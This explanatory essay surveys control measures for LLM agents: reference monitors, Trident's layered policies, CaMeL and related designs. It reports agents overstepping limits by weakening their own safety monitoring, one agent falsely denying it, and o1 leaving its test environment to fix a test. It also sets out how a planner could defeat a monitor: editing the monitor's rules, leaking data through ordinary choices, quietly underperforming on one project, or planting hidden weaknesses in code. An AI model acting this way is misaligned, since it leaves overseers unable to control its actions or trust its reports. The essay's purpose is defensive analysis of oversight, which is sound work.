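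- **Intelligence.** A system that chooses what to examine next learns more from less data. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size. An agent can also always choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided that it can learn when acting doesn't help.

The argument about speed is strong against human approval but weak against a reference monitor. Bhattarai and Vu set targets of less than 50 milliseconds for a monitor's decision and 25 milliseconds for updating labels. At those limits, the monitor would add 1.5% to the time of a five-second model call. Trident's approval requests could cause much longer delays. With GPT-4.1, a run took about 34 seconds, and the attacked runs averaged 0.91 requests. If the user took a minute to answer each one, waiting would take up about 60%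 of the total time, and even an infinitely fast model could finish the work only 1.6 times as quickly.

The argument about intelligence does apply to designs that separate planning from reading. Like the trial with a fixed size, CaMeL's program can't change course in ways the planner didn't foresee, though short answers restore some of that freedom. In principle, the best unrestricted agent could match any restricted one, but restrictions exist to guard against an agent's worst behavior. Developers also may not find the best unrestricted agent in practice. Baya, which had to write its program before visiting a website, completed more tasks than step-by-step agents with the same functions.

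### How much work people now delegate

The prediction that people would want systems that act has held up well. Companies are making their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* on If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

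Both companies' figures cover their own staff, who use agents more than most people do, and Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models. The figures still refute the idea that AI would remain an adviser because advice was good enough.

A company can delegate a lot of work to agents while ordinary code controls what they can reach and which of their changes go into a product. The examples of Claude and OpenAI's agents don't show that competition removes the controls on agents. Claude led its work under human supervision. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, so researchers still had to find and repair many failures.

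Less encouragingly, many individual users turn permission checks off. Competition seems likely to first remove the checks that make people wait, which favours a monitor that rarely requests approval over one that often does.

Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would be unlikely to slow down to adopt a difficult theory of safe AI either. He thought the right response was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. A comparable answer today would be to require every company to use a monitor, so that none gains an advantage by leaving it out. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the spread of agents, but expects the pressure toward agents to remain.

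### Who writes the policy

A monitor enforces only the rules someone has written for it, and a general-purpose assistant meets tasks that no administrator foresaw. A model could write the rules for each task, but it would then decide what the monitor allows, and so regain much of the authority that the monitor was meant to keep from models.

*Trident* answers this with three layers of policy:

1. The administrator writes the root policy before anyone uses the system. Neither the agent nor the user can change it.
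2. The policy model writes a ceiling for the current task, which narrows the root policy.
3. The task policy states what the agent may do at this moment. It grows when the monitor fills in the blank in a template or the user confirms a change.

A call runs without the user's approval only if the root policy, the ceiling and the task policy all allow it. The user can approve a call that the ceiling or the task policy doesn't allow, but not one that the root policy doesn't allow. So even if the policy model writes the worst rules it can, the agent can make only the calls that the root policy allows.

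The larger R is, the less reassuring this is. In the paper's example, the root policy lets the agent email colleagues and the contacts of approved vendors, pay up to $5,000 to any of three vendors, manage the user's calendar and share files within the company. A bad ceiling could allow all of that. The agent still couldn't pay a stranger, but it could send everyone at the company an event's attendee list, including people's dietary and access needs.

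Checking a model's rules against fixed limits therefore stops the model from regaining authority beyond what the root policy allows, but not within it. The root policy has to cover every task in its domain, so it allows more as agents take on more kinds of work. Separate root policies for finance, hiring and travel would help, at least for requests that stay within one of them.

A model could also draft the root policy. Reviewing the policy carefully once per deployment is more realistic than reviewing every task. A program could check some of its properties, for example that no rule allows a payment to an account that isn't on file. As with a computer-checked proof, the reviewer would then have to judge whether the property checked is the one the company needs.

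Bhattarai and Vu take the difficulty of writing rules more seriously than any other objection. They concede that no program can decide, for every possible series of actions, whether it is safe. They answer that a monitor only has to enforce what people have specified, and that it is acceptable for cautious rules to sometimes block legitimate work. They also argue that the difficulty favours fixed rules, since a model trained to be safe would be tackling the same impossible problem by matching patterns.

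That last step goes too far. A problem that no program can solve in every case may still be easy in most cases, and a model's judgement can help in situations that the rules don't mention. Usefulness may also fall more than they hope. They aim to block less than 5% of legitimate actions and to reduce task success by less than 10%. FIDES and CaMeL reduced task success by far more than that on AgentDojo. AgentCap came much closer, but its designers had written its policies for that benchmark.

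### A planner with aims of its own

Willison's two-model design and CaMeL protect the planner from untrusted text, which helps only if the planner itself follows the user's request. Foerster and colleagues call their planner trusted and assume an attacker can't access or modify it. Control-flow integrity then ensures that the agent follows the planner's plan, even if the user would object to it.

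A planner has an aim of its own, as meant here, if it reliably steers towards a result nobody asked for. Training could produce this by accident, for example by rewarding high scores on tasks a model can pass without doing what the user wanted. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. One case doesn't establish a tendency, but it is a reason to ask which protections would still work against a planner with its own aim.

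A guarantee holds for more capable agents if its proof assumes nothing about the models. Bhattarai and Vu treat the model as an untrusted component, so their theorem still holds, and no action runs if the monitor's function σ denies it. *Trident* also treats its three models as untrusted, and every call still has to pass the root policy.

Trident limits how many courses of action outside attackers can choose between. This offers less protection against the planner itself, because a hostile planner could do harm in every course of action, even if there were only one.

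Labels can fail for a similar reason. A system that trusts its planner also trusts the values that the planner writes into its calls. Suppose a planner makes up an account number and proposes a payment to it. Whether the rule stops the payment depends on what the rule compares the number with:

| System | What the rule requires | Does it stop the made-up account? |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, as tested | The planner's conversation contains nothing untrusted | No |
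| CapLite | The account appears in the user's request | Yes |
| ScopeGate | The account is on the operator's verified list | Yes |
| Trident, in the caterer example | The account comes from the record of a vendor on file | Yes |

Rules protect against both strangers and the planner itself if they compare a proposal with a record the planner can't write to. These rules also cause trouble when an errand legitimately involves someone new, so a company that distrusts its planner will have to accept more refusals or more requests for approval.

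Trident's requests for approval also remain fairly reliable with a more capable planner, because the monitor displays the call itself. The planner can't attach a persuasive explanation, as a coding agent can when it asks to run a command. But it can still choose what to propose and when, and a user who approves nearly everything will approve its bad proposals too.

### Harm that fits inside permitted actions

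In the caterer's errand, a hostile planner could pay the wrong vendor on file, leave the invoice unpaid or send Jane a misleading reply. It could also leak information without sending anything that looks secret. Choosing between two acceptable meeting times conveys one bit to anyone who knows the code, and an ordinary sentence in an email can convey far more. If the planner and the quarantined model are copies of the same model, they might work towards the same result without exchanging a message about it.

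An agent with a broader job has more ways to do harm even when the monitor works as designed. A coding agent could write a repair that passes every test but contains a weakness only the agent knows about. A research agent could do good work on most projects and quietly poor work on one. An office assistant could do a little harm in each of a thousand errands without ever reaching a limit that resets with each task.

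Bhattarai and Vu claim only that their design provides authorisation security, which means that nothing forbidden happens. They distinguish this from overall safety, which means that nothing harmful happens. An agent with six narrow actions can do little harm within its policy, but one that runs a week of experiments can do a great deal, and no rule about individual calls will catch it. As an agent's permissions become more useful, a larger share of the remaining danger comes from actions they allow.

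### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

An agent can also undermine the code that limits it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had described two cases in October. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task past any obstacle, but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation.

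Two cases aren't enough to show that the agents wanted to escape oversight. The false denial is also hard to interpret, since models give wrong accounts of their actions for innocent reasons too. But the reason for the behavior hardly matters to someone designing a monitor, because code that blocks an agent from changing the monitoring works whether the agent is hostile or overeager.

The theorem about σ depends on this refusal because it assumes that σ stays the same. Suppose the permitted actions include editing the configuration file from which σ reads its rules. The agent proposes an edit, the original function σ₀ allows it, and the edit replaces σ₀ with a function σ₁ that allows everything. Every step was permitted when it happened, so the theorem is never violated, but it no longer provides any protection.

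Computer security has required tamper-proof monitors since James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force, which Bhattarai and Vu cite as the origin of the reference monitor. Anderson's monitor also had to check every access and be small enough for people to analyse completely. To prevent tampering, an agent should hold no credentials that can change the monitor, its rules or its logs.

The arrangement is easy to set up for an assistant that books hotels. It is harder for agents that maintain a company's software, because the monitoring is also software that someone has to update. A company could let only people update the monitoring, or treat the agent's changes to it as proposals that take effect only after a separate review. Either choice would somewhat slow the work that AI companies are delegating most quickly.

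### Models that don't act, and models that don't want to

If so much of the danger lies in permitted actions, part of the solution has to come from the models themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building a powerful model with no goals, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty. The aim is a system that understands the world without trying to change it or please anyone.

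Scientist AI could also serve as a guard for agents that do act. Before an agent's proposal takes effect, the guard would estimate the probability that the proposal causes harm, and code would block it if the estimate was above a threshold. This could catch proposals that no access policy can, such as the repair with a hidden weakness or the misleading reply to Jane. It also avoids part of the argument from competition, because the agent still does the work.

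The guard is still a model, though, so its estimates can be wrong. To judge a very capable agent's plans, it would have to predict their consequences about as well as the agent does. Gwern doubts that a system without agency can match an agent's abilities, because choosing what to investigate is part of what makes a system intelligent. Someone could also add goals to a model built without them. A short program that repeatedly prompts such a model for the best next step and carries it out would turn the model into an agent, so the safety of the design depends partly on who controls that program.

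Microsoft has instead drafted rules for how its own models should behave. According to Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026), the draft requires models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to count any violation of the code as a failure. Revell (*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026) reports that it runs to 37 pages and should guide the development of models from 2027. The draft calls controlling superhuman AI "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (quoted in MediaPost, *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026).

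Counting a violation as a failure discourages the planner from working around the rules, which a monitor alone does not do. When a monitor refuses a call, the planner may look for a permitted route to the same result, and sometimes the user would want it to. An agent whose only goal is to finish the task will treat every refusal as an obstacle, which may be what happened at OpenAI. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well its models will follow it. Until code enforces a rule, a model may break it, even if training makes that much less likely than a line in a prompt does.

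People who expect trustworthiness instilled by training to matter more than monitors can argue from the same facts. Nobody can write rules against every harmful way of using a permitted action. The more work people delegate, the more they depend on what an agent does in cases the rules don't cover, just as a company depends more on an executive's character than on a list of forbidden transactions. Bhattarai and Vu largely agree. They are optimistic that training can prevent harm from authorised actions, and object only to relying on it for authorisation.

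This argument is convincing about where the remaining risk lies, but it doesn't make monitors redundant. Companies limit what even trusted executives can sign alone, partly because they can't be certain whom to trust. Developers face the same uncertainty about models, and it may grow, since a capable planner with its own aims could behave well whenever it seemed to be under test. A monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent behaves in tests. Developers can therefore widen an agent's permissions as evidence of its reliability accumulates, much as Karnofsky suggested for his tools, while still requiring approval for the few irreversible actions from code that the agent can't change.
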